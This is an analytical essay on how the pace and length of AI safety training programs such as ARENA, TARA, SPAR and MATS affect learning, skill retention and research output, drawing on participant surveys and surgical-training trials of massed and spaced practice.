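The median fellow also gained five professional contacts and five potential collaborators. Research taste improved, which fits the case for fellowships, but it improved less than breadth of knowledge, much of which fellows could probably have gained from reading and talks. This comparison is rough because the scales measure different things. There was also no control group, and some fellows would have improved over ten weeks of research elsewhere.

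Fellows in the eight-week summer program reported a gain of 1.75 points on breadth, 0.18 less than in the ten-week program. This difference is not a reliable measure of what the two extra weeks added, because the summer fellows first rated themselves just after the alignment course, which was designed to teach breadth, and so probably started from a higher level. MATS measured taste differently that summer, by asking fellows at the end how much their ability to steer their own research had improved, so their average answer of 6.9 out of 10 cannot be compared with the winter figure.

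Mentors also disagree about how to build research taste. Some in summer 2023 played down finished work and encouraged fellows to change direction often, so that they would get more practice at judging ideas. This takes less time than carrying one question through to the end, since a fellow could try and drop several ideas in a month or two. It may also have left fellows with fewer publications. More of them named their publication record as an obstacle to a research career at the end of that summer than at the start. The number fell the following winter, and Rocket and colleagues suggest that fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of changing direction repeatedly.

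## The case for part-time programs over several months

Bootcamps and full-time fellowships exclude capable people who cannot leave a job, a degree or a family for a month or more. In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Yanni Kyriacos told potential funders that ARENA was out of reach for most technical people in Australia and New Zealand because it was very selective and required moving overseas and taking a long break from work. Kyriacos proposed a local course that people could take while keeping their jobs.

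Jobs only partly explain who attended. TARA reported that 45% of participants in its first run, in 2025, were full-time professionals. Many of the others were students, some of whom could perhaps have attended a bootcamp during a long vacation.

A slower pace may also leave more time to absorb the material. Deco, a career changer who studied the ARENA curriculum, argues in *Deco's Quick takes* that its pace encourages people to skim the reading so that they can finish a set of exercises in a day. Deco thought this worked well for a first look at a topic, but got more from writing flashcards, watching videos and doing extra reading, and made a copy of the syllabus to follow more slowly. ARENA does not expect people who use its free online materials to keep up with the participants in London. This is only one person's experience, though, and not everyone will use the extra time this way.

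Part-time courses are also cheaper to run. TARA's founder, Kyriacos, considered making the program a residential bootcamp but estimated that flights and housing would multiply the budget by five to ten. The proposal left open a switch to a bootcamp later if funding allowed. Kyriacos therefore chose the part-time format at least partly to save money, rather than from a settled belief that people learn better one day a week.

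### TARA's fourteen Saturdays

*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where They Are* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) describes TARA's pilot, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. The organisers chose 21 of 46 applicants based on written applications, without interviews. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars. Participants got back 165 dollars if they attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project, and 19 met both conditions.

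Each Saturday session ran from 9:30 to 17:00 and began with an hour's lecture. Participants then programmed in pairs, changing partners each week. The only teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, supported both cities remotely. In the original plan, each group of up to six people would get about an hour and a half of a teaching assistant's time a week, so participants had to rely heavily on their partners. This did not always work, because some partners were less engaged than others and some participants felt that differences in skill held them back.

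Outside the project weeks, participants also studied an average of 3 hours 25 minutes between Saturdays. This brought a typical week to about 11 hours, near the bottom of the 10 to 15 hours Kyriacos had planned. The whole course took roughly 143 hours (14 Saturdays of 7.5 hours, plus 11 weeks of study at home), including lunches but not any weekday work on projects.

The ARENA curriculum lasts five weeks, counted in the table as 25 working days. TARA covered about one of those days each Saturday. At that rate, the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers cut some of it.

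| Topic | ARENA (days) | TARA pilot (Saturdays) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5 (optional) | 3 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 3 |
| Project | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **14** |

The course dropped reinforcement learning but kept all the time for interpretability. This left a large gap, since AI companies use reinforcement learning to train their leading models, and several participants asked for it in their feedback. Gardner-Challis and Castaing thought better organisation could make room for it without lengthening the course, and they also suggested dropping the least useful ARENA exercises. TARA listed reinforcement learning among the topics for its first 2026 round, which still lasted 14 weeks.

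In the three project weeks, participants worked on their own questions with help from the teaching assistant, the organisers and one another. Some added tests to a public collection of evaluations for language models, and one person designed an evaluation of how well models understand their own abilities. Everyone had to present at the end. Although 84% were very or extremely satisfied with the help they got, the organisers thought offering ready-made project proposals might lead to better work.

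Each week, TARA asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the previous week's main ideas to a newcomer. Most were moderately to very confident. They had the most trouble with the eighth week, on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Because participants were rating material from a week earlier, their answers are slightly better evidence of retention than a form filled in at the end of the day would be. They are still self-ratings, though, and TARA did not report a test of whether participants could explain the ideas.

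TARA participants put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. Gardner-Challis and Castaing conclude that the course's structure was essential. If these estimates were accurate, about eight of the 19 would have finished alone, so structure mattered much more to some participants than to others. The comparison also slightly favors TARA over self-study, because TARA participants did not cover the whole curriculum.

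The time between sessions was probably the weakest part of the design. People who need a timetable to study on Saturdays may well need one during the week too. The organisers suggested adding more structure and shared working hours on weekdays to help people engage with the material.

### Was fourteen weeks a good length?

Of the 19 people who finished TARA, seven (37%) said the program's length was about right, seven (37%) said it was a little too long, and five (26%) said it was a little too short. Gardner-Challis and Castaing describe this feedback as mixed but take it to suggest that 14 weeks was a good length.

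This reading has some support, since the complaints nearly balance, a longer or shorter course might not have pleased more people, and nobody was offered a much better alternative. But 12 of the 19 would have preferred a different length. The results also leave out the two people who did not finish and anyone who did not apply because they could not give up 14 Saturdays. Both groups seem more likely to have considered the course too long than too short.

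The answers also don't separate length from content. A participant who missed reinforcement learning might have called the course too short, while one who struggled with the exercises might have called it too long. Neither answer shows whether they would have liked the same material spread over, say, seven weeks at two days a week.

By comparison, almost all the complaints about length after ARENA's sixth run were that five weeks was too short. The groups were so small and the courses so different that the contrast could have many causes. One possibility is that giving up every Saturday for three months becomes tiring even when the weekly hours are modest.

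TARA has grown quickly, though the 2026 rounds have not settled the case for part-time programs. Shortly before the first round began in March, *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported about 75 accepted participants in six cities, with nine places left. One round thus took in almost as many people as ARENA trains in a year, which is a strong practical argument for a format that needs no housing and only a remote teacher. For the second round, TARA considered 12 cities, from Auckland to Delhi.

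So far TARA has released only headline results. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports a 90% likelihood of recommending the course and says that 95% of participants were very or extremely satisfied with how TARA managed it. The 95% figure must include people from 2026, because all pilot respondents were that satisfied. Broeren does not separate the rounds, and neither figure covers the program's length or how much participants learned.

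### One course at two speeds

A cleaner test would be to teach the same material at two speeds. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, already does this with *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course. People can take it over six days at five hours a day or over six weeks at five hours a week, and BlueDot says the content is the same. Each of the six units has two to three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video discussion with about eight other participants.

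BlueDot does not appear to have published separate results for the two versions. Even if it did, a simple comparison could mislead, because people with a free week would tend to choose the intensive version and people with jobs the slower one. BlueDot could avoid this selection effect by randomly assigning applicants who are happy with either version, then testing them some months later. The results would still apply only loosely to ARENA or TARA, whose participants spend most of their time writing code.

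An older BlueDot course offers a little evidence on the effect of lengthening a part-time program. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot added a session, and therefore a week, to the June 2024 version. Attendance at the eighth session was 67%, down from 71% in the March version, and Jones suggests that the extra week might be the reason. But the share of participants who completed a project rose from 36% to 50%. The two versions had different participants and somewhat different content, and the four-point drop in attendance is small enough to be chance.

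### Research in spare hours

SPAR is a part-time program in which participants do research instead of following a syllabus. Applicants browse a list of projects and apply to the ones they want. Those accepted for spring 2026 learned of their acceptance in early February, shortly before the program began. They worked with their mentor and often a small team, then presented the results at Demo Day, an online conference with posters, talks and a careers fair.

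SPAR does not require research experience and says many of its mentees have none. This opens it to some people who would struggle to get into a full-time fellowship, although individual projects can require particular skills.

SPAR's hours are unusually flexible. On its January 2026 homepage, SPAR raised the upper limit from 20 hours a week to 40, while still describing the program as designed to fit around other commitments. A mentee at the new limit would work about as many hours as a participant at LASR Labs, so SPAR allows part-time work but doesn't require it. In an older FAQ for applicants, SPAR said an organiser would contact anyone whose projects totalled more than 30 hours a week to make sure they could sustain the workload.

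Flexible hours also make it easier to recruit mentors. SPAR asks mentors for only 2 to 10 hours a week, and typically looks for research experience equivalent to a late-stage doctoral student's or a MATS fellow's. Researchers who could not host someone full-time may be able to mentor online for two hours a week. SPAR had more than 120 mentors for spring 2026.

The main difficulty is that some parts of a research project take about the same number of hours no matter how few someone has. In the illustrative budget for a twelve-week fellowship, everything other than experiments took 240 hours. A mentee working 5 hours a week would run out of time long before working that many. SPAR reduces the problem by having mentors propose the projects, which saves much of the time spent choosing a question, and teams can divide up the remaining work. But when mentors propose the projects, mentees get less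 practice at choosing questions, which is a large part of the case for full-time fellowships.

Someone who works in short sessions also has to remember where they left off each time. A mentee with one free evening a week could spend much of it rereading code and notes. But a part-time researcher loses almost no working time to an experiment that runs overnight, and a mentor has several days to answer a question before the next session. Which effect is larger probably depends on the project. Reading and writing about policy should be easier to split into short sessions than debugging a complicated experiment.

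SPAR mentors and mentees can also continue working together after the program's three months, and SPAR says that many do. Someone who has kept their job can carry on for another two months without a new visa, a lease or more leave, though they will spend more evenings and weekends working.

### The delay objection

The main objection to studying slowly is that it postpones research. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a guide by a former participant, warns that people studying alone will probably be slower than those taking the program in London. A commenter on the guide at LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that people outside a bootcamp probably should not try to cover all the material. At one day a week, the 20 working days before ARENA's capstone would take 20 weeks, which the commenter rounded up to half a year. During that time, they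 would be putting off the projects that lead to further opportunities and using material designed for a bootcamp without the support of one.

The objection slightly overstates the length, since 20 weeks is closer to four and a half months, but it is a good one. Other programs and employers can judge a finished project more easily than a set of completed exercises. People also learn from projects which skills they lack, and can then study those instead of guessing in advance.

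The commenter's point applies less strongly to TARA than to someone working through the whole curriculum alone, because TARA taught for 11 weeks before starting projects and provided partners and a teaching assistant. TARA also cut parts of the curriculum, much as the commenter recommended. A former ARENA teaching assistant has likewise argued that most of the curriculum's value comes from a subset of the exercises.

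TARA's participants still started their projects about seven weeks later than they would have at ARENA. For people who cannot attend ARENA, though, the realistic alternative to TARA is to start a project straight away in their spare time, perhaps through SPAR. After 11 weeks, they would be nearing the end of a SPAR project instead of just starting their own at TARA. The better choice depends on whether they already have the skills to be useful. A software engineer who has trained neural networks might do better at SPAR. Someone who has never built one could spend much of the three months catching up, which would slow the project and try the mentor's patience.

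Gardner-Challis and Castaing write that TARA "isn't meant to replace" intensive residential programs, which they still consider invaluable for people who can attend them. TARA is for people at an earlier stage, who may have taken an introductory course but lack the technical skills for a selective fellowship. The organisers hope to prepare them for programs such as MATS and LASR Labs. They estimate that the format keeps at least 70% of the quality of existing programs, but this is best read as a guess because the pilot had no residential group for comparison.

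This answers the delay objection for people who need the skills first, but it works less well for people whose circumstances will not change. Someone who cannot leave Melbourne for five weeks is unlikely to be able to leave for thirteen, so preparing them for a full-time fellowship in London only postpones the problem. Gardner-Challis and Castaing also admit that they gave participants too little guidance about what to do after the course.

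For these people, another part-time program may be a more natural next step. According to the profile page *Zac Broeren*, for example, Broeren completed the TARA pilot in 2025 and got into SPAR the same year. The two programs together take about 27 weeks, and participants can stay in their own city and keep their job throughout. ARENA followed by LASR Labs would take 18 weeks of full-time work in London, plus any wait between them.

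## How fast skills are learned and whether they last

The fullest figures on how quickly people learn in these programs come from ARENA, which asks participants to rate their own skills before the first day and again on the last. On its scale, 1 is a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert. ARENA published these averages for the 26 people who completed its eighth run, in May and June 2026:

| Self-rated skill | Before | After | Change |
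|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole topics** | | | |
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | +2.3 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | +2.7 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 (6.3 in the detailed results) | +2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | +3.6 |
| **Single tasks** | | | |
| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 | +2.6 |
| Finding the part of a model behind a behaviour | 4.3 | 7.9 | +3.6 |
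| Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 | +4.6 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 | +4.7 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 | +3.1 |
| Building a language model agent | 4.5 | 8.3 | +3.8 |

Participants became far more confident that they could build agents with DQN and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, but their rating of their command of the whole subject rose only three points. This may be because they had just built such agents in the exercises, while after a week of reinforcement learning they had also seen how much of the field they didn't know. The task ratings probably reflect what ARENA taught more closely. For evaluations, however, confidence in designing one rose less than confidence in the subject generally.

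The higher final score for evaluations may partly reflect fresher memories, since participants rated everything on 26 June, one week after they finished evaluations and three weeks after they finished interpretability. Neural network fundamentals came first and still scored 8.0 at the end, but participants had used that material in every later week.

In each ARENA run from the fifth, in spring 2025, to the eighth, participants' average confidence ratings for interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points on a ten-point scale. ARENA therefore seems to raise confidence by roughly the same amount whoever attends. It is also possible that people who have just finished a hard course tend to rate themselves about three points higher.

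### What the ratings leave out

ARENA's survey may understate how much participants learned. Participants in the sixth run said that as they learned more, they noticed gaps they had not known about when they first rated themselves, so their first ratings may have been too high.

ARENA has since tried to check this by asking participants, at the end, how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh run, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought their ratings had been about right, a significant minority said too low, and only two said too high. The eighth run's gains may therefore be slightly overstated, which is the opposite of what participants in the sixth run had suggested.

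This check still relies on participants' opinions. ARENA did not report giving them the same practical test before and after the course, so the rise from 2.9 to 7.6 for building a PPO agent measures their confidence rather than how many of them could build one. There was also no control group. Eight of the 26 came from AI safety work or fellowships, and some participants would have learned part of the material that summer anyway.

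The surveys provide even less evidence about whether the skills last, because they stop on the final day of the program. ARENA already sets applicants a coding test, so it could presumably give former participants a short exercise six months after they finish. Giving the same exercise to similar applicants who did not attend would make the results much more useful.

### Compared with studying alone

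ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own. It spends one week on each of four topics, so an answer of three weeks means the participant thought the course was three times as fast as studying alone. The table gives the average answers for four runs and the number of people who thought the course was too short or too long.

| Run | People | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Total | Too short / too long |
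|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (spring 2025) | 28 | 2.2 weeks | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 2 / 2 |
| Sixth (autumn 2025) | 27 | 2.5 weeks | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 8 / 1 |
| Seventh (winter 2026) | 29 | 1.6 weeks | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 5 / 1 |
| Eighth (summer 2026) | 26 | 2.6 weeks | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 6 / 0 |

In the eighth run, participants estimated that four weeks of teaching had replaced 9.6 weeks of self-study, a ratio of 2.4. They thought they had saved 2.3 weeks on reinforcement learning, 1.6 on fundamentals and 1.4 on interpretability, but only 0.3 on evaluations. If these estimates are right, someone who can attend only part of such a course would lose the least by studying evaluations at home.

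The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4 in the eighth run, even though ARENA had added material to the interpretability week. AI tutors may have made self-study easier, but that should also have lowered the estimate for reinforcement learning, which rose. Or participants may have learned less of the material. Some reported that they and others had got only about halfway through what ARENA intended for the week, and reaching that level alone would take less time.

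These estimates measure the value of the teaching and setting more than that of the curriculum. ARENA asked participants in its fourth run how long the fundamentals would take someone who had its materials, and the average answer was 2.3 weeks. ARENA does not say how many hours a week of self-study includes. If participants imagined weeks like those at ARENA, with about 30 working hours, 9.6 weeks comes to 288 hours, which would take about 26 weeks at the 11 hours a week that TARA's participants typically studied.

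The 2.4 figure could be too high, because participants who enjoyed the course might exaggerate how much time it saved them. It could also be too low, because people tend to underestimate how long a job will take them, especially one they have never had to do alone. To answer the question, participants also had to assume that they would have finished alone. One participant in the eighth run doubted they would have learned "even 10%" of the material that way, which is hard to express as a number of weeks. Many of TARA's participants had similar doubts.

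### Was five weeks enough?

Across the four runs, 21 of 110 participants called ARENA too short, four called it too long, and the other 85 were content with its length. ARENA reports that in the fifth run, two participants wanted more time and two wanted less. Since then, almost all the complaints have been that the course was too short.

In the sixth run, people who wanted more time mostly wanted it for interpretability and the capstone, though one added, "maybe it's also just that I enjoyed it too much". In the seventh, some felt there was more to learn and would have liked to stay longer. These are requests for more content, so they are little evidence of whether ARENA teaches too fast.

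The six complaints in the eighth run are better evidence about pace. These participants wanted time to review the material, organise what they had learned and catch up if they fell behind. Around ten of the 26 also criticised the morning lectures, most often for feeling rushed, though a similar number praised them. ARENA had recently finished its largest curriculum expansion so far without adding a week, which may be why participants started asking for time to digest the material. However, this group also had more academics and fewer software engineers than the one before.

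Participants suggested several changes that would not lengthen the course. ARENA could lengthen the lectures and shorten pair programming, or ask people to read the material first and use a later session for questions. It could also hand out a map of the main concepts the evening before. ARENA is considering afternoon drop-in sessions on the hardest days. These changes would help people follow the material on the day, but only the later question session would have them revisit it.

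### One curriculum on several schedules

Comparing ARBOx, CAMBRIA and TARA, which all use ARENA's curriculum, might seem a good way to find the best pace, and so might comparing them with the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, by two organisers, describes the Finnish course, in which 12 people studied remotely for five weeks and then spent a sixth week in Finland on projects.

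| Course | Schedule | Taught days | Project days | What it cut from ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx, second run | 2 weeks | 7 | 3 | Evaluations, three days of reinforcement learning and most of the fundamentals |
| CAMBRIA | 3 weeks | 15 in total, including the project | | Concentrates on interpretability and reinforcement learning |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 20 | 5 | Nothing |
| Finnish bootcamp, full-time track | 6 weeks | 20, plus recap days | 5 | Nothing |
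| TARA pilot | 14 Saturdays | 11 | 3 | Reinforcement learning and some of the fundamentals and evaluations |

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former teaching assistant, describes the ARBOx schedule. The first week had a day on image-recognition networks, a day on transformers and three days on interpretability. The second had two days of reinforcement learning and three days for a project. The timetable may have differed slightly for later participants, but OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025) and its call for 2026 both mention only a brief introduction to reinforcement learning.

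ARBOx covers about one ARENA topic per day, much like TARA does on its Saturdays. So ARBOx is shorter than ARENA mainly because it teaches fewer topics, and TARA is longer mainly because its topics are a week apart. Neither course is evidence of what would happen if people spent twice as long on the same exercises.

The courses also cut different topics. ARBOx dropped evaluations, which ARENA's participants thought they could learn almost as quickly alone. TARA dropped reinforcement learning, which had the longest estimated self-study time of any topic in the eighth ARENA run. By these estimates, TARA would have saved its participants more time by keeping reinforcement learning and leaving evaluations for self-study, but evaluations may be more useful in the jobs they want.

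CAMBRIA is harder to classify because it has not published a day-by-day timetable. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists a three-week run in New York in July 2026, focused on interpretability and reinforcement learning. A participant in CAMBRIA's first run thought the content was excellent but very packed, and found it easy to lose sight of the larger picture in the details of the code. They suggested recap sessions to help people digest the material, and found the capstone too compressed.

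The Finnish bootcamp did include a recap day after each five-day block, when participants could return to difficult material or finish exercises. They also read two short pieces about research strategy and discussed them in groups for an hour and a half. They liked the readings, but their opinions of the discussions ranged from great to mild. The four ARENA topics took six days each, and the organisers kept the last day for pitching projects, so the remote study lasted five working weeks. The recap days added four days to ARENA's four weeks of teaching.

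About half of the Finnish participants were part-time, but the course is a poor test of pace because each track had only about six people and one of the organisers chose a smaller set of exercises for each part-timer. The organisers also encouraged pair programming, which is part of what makes ARENA work, but participants did it only a few times, partly because they were in different time zones and moved through the material at different speeds.

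ARBOx's participants seem to have been about as happy with two weeks as ARENA's were with five. Of the 19 who answered a survey after ARBOx's second run, 14 were happy with the length and the other five (26%) would have preferred a longer course, compared with 23% in ARENA's eighth run. More people would probably have complained if two weeks were clearly too short to learn anything well. However, they had all chosen a two-week course and may have judged it by what they expected from two weeks.

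Lester, the president of OAISI, has worked on evaluating ARBOx and reports that participants rated it 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills. Lester thinks much of the value lies in confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, and that these probably grow more slowly with each extra week. If so, many people could get more than 40% of ARENA's value from a course 40% as long.

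This makes ARBOx efficient, but someone with five free weeks cares about how much they learn in total. Lester expects most such people to learn faster at ARENA than by attending ARBOx and then finding something else to do for three weeks. The former teaching assistant is more sceptical about the extra material. As an ARENA participant, they worked through only two of the five large interpretability exercise sets offered at the end of that week. They could later help teach all five after skimming the start of the other three, though someone who goes on to teach a course probably learns its contents faster than most.

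### Trials of massed and spaced practice

Researchers in other fields have tested more directly how the spacing of sessions affects learning. *Teaching Surgical Skills* (Moulton, Dubrowski and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 38 junior surgeons learned to join tiny blood vessels under a microscope. The researchers randomly assigned half to four sessions in one day (massed practice) and half to the same four sessions a week apart (spaced practice). Both groups had 330 minutes of training, including 155 hands-on.

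The surgeons first practised stitches on a rubber drain, then joined plastic arteries, and spent the last two sessions on arteries from turkey thighs. They took a short stitching test before and after every session. Two experts watched videos of the tests without knowing which group each surgeon was in, and sensors counted the surgeons' hand movements.

The two groups learned at the same rate and did about equally well on the test at the end of training. About a month after their last session, the weekly group was faster, used fewer hand movements and got better overall ratings from the experts. The surgeons then repaired the main artery of a live, anaesthetised rat, which was harder than anything in the training. Experts again rated the weekly group higher on every measure. Three of the 19 surgeons taught in one day tore the vessel beyond repair, compared with none in the weekly group, but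 that difference could be due to chance. The groups did not differ clearly in how quickly they worked on the rat, or in whether the repaired vessel bled or stayed open.

A later microsurgery trial, *Randomized controlled trial comparing the effectiveness of mass and spaced learning*, had a similar result. The massed and spaced groups did not differ overall during training, but the spaced group scored better a month later. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the teaching.

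These results suggest that judging a bootcamp on its last day can mislead. Anyone who had surveyed or tested Moulton's surgeons straight after training would have concluded that the schedule made no difference. One participant in ARENA's eighth run said that on the day they built GPT-2, they felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours". They may well have learned a lot, but that feeling is weak evidence of how much they would remember a month later.

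### Applying the trials to a five-week course

ARENA is not equivalent to the one-day group, because its participants sleep between sessions and have weekends off. That gives them far more spacing than surgeons who do everything in a day, so the useful comparison between ARENA and TARA is of daily and weekly sessions.

A Belgian-led trial by De Win and colleagues (2013) gave 145 medical students six 90-minute sessions of keyhole-surgery training on different schedules. Groups had three sessions a day, two a day, one a day, one every other day or one a week. Another group trained weekly and could also practise between sessions. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of 41 studies by De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues (2025), includes the trial.

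At the end of training, students with one session a day did better than those with weekly sessions or several sessions a day. After six months, the only significant difference was that the daily group still did better than the group with three sessions a day. Weekly practice never did significantly better than daily practice, which is encouraging for bootcamps. The trial gives no evidence that people would remember more if ARENA moved its lessons to Saturdays.

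Other trials also suggest that longer gaps stop helping at some point. In a 2011 study by Mitchell and colleagues, which the same review covers, 24 trainee surgeons learned to join blood vessels in either weekly or monthly sessions. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how well they learned or retained the skill. Tang, Østdal and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 39 medical students to shorter or longer gaps between keyhole-surgery sessions and also found no difference. Both trials were small and could have missed a modest effect, but neither gives evidence that a week is a better gap than a day.

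The surgeons in these trials practised much the same skill in every session, whereas ARENA mostly moves to a new topic each day, and TARA mostly does so each Saturday. A TARA participant who studies an interpretability method on one Saturday has spent a single day on it, just like someone at ARENA. Spreading a curriculum over more weeks spaces out practice only if people return to what they have already learned.

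Participants practise some skills repeatedly without any planned review. They write PyTorch code in most weeks of ARENA and need to understand transformers for much of the later material. TARA's participants may also have revisited topics in their three and a half hours of study between Saturdays. An organiser who wanted more spaced practice could, for example, return to an interpretability exercise during the reinforcement learning week. This would leave less time for new material, but it might improve retention more than adding weeks to the program would.

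Forgetting code is also less of a worry than forgetting how to stitch an artery, because researchers can look up the details of PPO or ask a coding agent to write it. They still need to remember that the method exists, when to use it and what a broken version looks like. The results of the surgical trials may apply to this kind of judgement, since Moulton and colleagues note that surgery involves more thinking than many physical skills, but their study did not test judgement separately.

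Trials like these also leave out some practical difficulties of a spaced course, such as participants dropping out before they can benefit from the later sessions. Nobody dropped out of Moulton's study, which asked for only four sessions. TARA lost two of its 21 participants over 14 Saturdays, and ARENA's eighth run lost one of 27. These numbers are too small to show that part-time courses lose more people than full-time ones.

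### Keeping and using the skills

How much people use a skill after a course may matter as much as how the course was scheduled. De Andres Crespo and colleagues found that how much surgeons forgot depended on the complexity of the task, how well they had learned it and the length of the break. In one study they describe, 36 medical students had two days of keyhole-surgery training. Those tested six weeks later had kept their skills, while those tested after 11 weeks had kept the easier ones but become worse at harder tasks such as tying knots.

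Other studies in the review found different timescales. Nine trainees who completed ten sessions on a surgical simulator still had their skills after six months, but had fallen back to their starting level after 18 months without practice. In another study, 19 orthopaedic residents showed no decline over six months, whether or not they practised. The review gives no single figure for how long a skill lasts, and there would be little reason to apply one to machine learning.

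People who go straight from a bootcamp to a fellowship or job in the field probably forget less than those who return to unrelated work. At the end of ARENA's eighth run, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety positions due to start within four months. Most of the others were applying or planning to apply, and may have had to wait longer. A small project in the weeks after the course might help people in that position remember the material, particularly the harder parts.

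Participants may also remember the exercises without being able to use them in research. Moulton's surgeons did better on a harder task, but that task resembled their training. A former ARENA participant who later completed MATS, commenting on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, thought that solving ARENA's problems had done little to improve their research. They valued the confidence, friendships and contact with researchers more, and thought most of the really valuable content could fit into a week. Another commenter thought ARENA's purpose was to show skilled programmers how to run experiments quickly, which is only part of doing research.

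The former participant would prefer people to learn technical skills when a project requires them, and thinks they could learn the core material from one week of ARENA in about a week. They would forget less because they would use the skill immediately. But beginners may not know which skill they need, and a fellow with twelve weeks for a project might not want to spend one of them studying reinforcement learning.

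That week could be shorter for people who have learned the material before. In a study of ten first-year surgical residents, simulator skills declined significantly from the fourth month, but the residents needed much less practice to recover them than to learn them initially. If the same is true of programming skills, a bootcamp could still save people time after they have forgotten many of the details. OAISI has been following up with ARBOx participants after six months, which could show how much of the material they still use. To measure how much skill they have retained, OAISI would also need to give them something to build.

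## How long a research project takes to finish

A research project can count as finished at several points. The earliest is a presentation, such as a talk or poster for other participants on the last day. Next is a public write-up, which could be a blog post, code or a preprint (a paper posted online without review). The third is a paper at a workshop, a small meeting attached to a large conference that often accepts short or early work after a light review. The hardest to reach is a main conference paper at a leading machine learning venue such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where reviewers reject most submissions.

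A researcher can reach the first two steps at any time by deciding to stop. The other two depend on reviewers and fixed dates. A fellow whose program ends in March may have to wait until May for the next NeurIPS deadline, and then several months for a decision.

Programs also report different stages of a project. Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows produced papers, but not how many of those papers passed review. MATS includes blog posts and code in its count of published work. The best-known figure from LASR Labs covers only papers accepted at NeurIPS. The table shows what each program has reported, with hours for the full-time fellowships based on a 40-hour week.

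| Program | Time for the project | Hours per person | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA capstone, 2026 | 1 week | About 30 | Participants' opinions only |
| TARA pilot, 2025 | 3 Saturdays | About 22, plus any weekday work | 19 people finished a project; 2 outputs published within about six months |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 3 months, part-time | 65–260 | More than 90 projects presented |
| LASR Labs, spring 2025 | 12 weeks, in teams of 3–4 | 480 | Half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS |
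| Anthropic, first cohort, 2025 | 6 months | About 1,040 | Over 80% of fellows produced papers |
| MATS with extension, 2024 | 10 weeks plus 4 months | About 1,060 | 75% of fellows published in some form |

The longer programs have better records, but they also choose more experienced people and give them more help, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the extra time.

### Projects of one to three weeks

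ARENA's participants had five days, from 22 to 26 June 2026, for their capstones, minus the time spent on careers events. ARENA reports that several wanted more time for projects. It had also added a hackathon to this run, where everyone could try another small project of their own, and participants liked having both the hackathon and the capstone. Only three of the 26 chose the capstone and careers week as their favourite part of the curriculum.

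CAMBRIA's capstone also seems to have been short on time. One participant found it too compressed, even though they could use language models freely for the project after using almost none during the exercises.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would replace ARENA's exercises with one-week research projects. One commenter thought that a week allowed "quick initial explorations but not much else", and that tooling problems alone could take hours to fix. The proposal accepts that many projects would fail, because failure is normal in research and the main purpose would be to learn. Participants would still have to show their results to other programs, which could then judge the work instead of relying on ARENA's name.

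TARA's project phase lasted three weeks, compared with one week for ARENA's capstone, but it had only three sessions, all on Saturdays. Unless TARA participants worked a lot on weekdays, they had less time to work on their projects than ARENA participants did. They did have more days between sessions to leave an experiment running or think about a result.

TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that the organisers encouraged participants to publish something from their project, such as a blog post or code. One participant was turning a project into a paper on removing knowledge of bioweapons from language models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Six months after the course, TARA counted two published research outputs from the project phase. If each came from a different person, about one in ten of those who finished had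 published something.

That seems a reasonable result for around 22 hours of scheduled work by people who had mostly just learned the techniques. Some TARA participants also chose projects that suited the time available. Someone adding an existing test to a public collection knows from the start what the finished code has to do, whereas someone asking whether language models plan ahead, as another participant did, could spend three weeks learning that the question needs to be narrower.

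### Three months, part-time or in a team

SPAR's mentees work part-time for about three months. At its online Demo Day in December 2025, SPAR presented more than 90 projects from that round. SPAR says projects from earlier rounds were accepted at ICML and NeurIPS, so part-time researchers can reach conference acceptance, the hardest step. It doesn't say how many did or how long they kept working after the program.

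Working in a team makes up for some of the hours lost by working part-time. Three SPAR mentees who each work 15 hours a week for 13 weeks put in 585 hours in total, compared with 480 for a full-time fellow working alone for 12 weeks. The mentees will spend some of that time explaining things to one another.

Volunteer projects also risk losing people along the way. EleutherAI, a research group that develops AI models in the open, reports that two of the 12 projects in its Summer of Open AI Research stopped after the first week. The other ten continued to the end, with 99 of the 142 accepted participants still active. The organisers thought this was surprisingly good retention. Some participants kept working after the event, often for several months, and published results only then. A count of publications on the program's last day would have missed most of them, and the same is probably true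 of SPAR and TARA.

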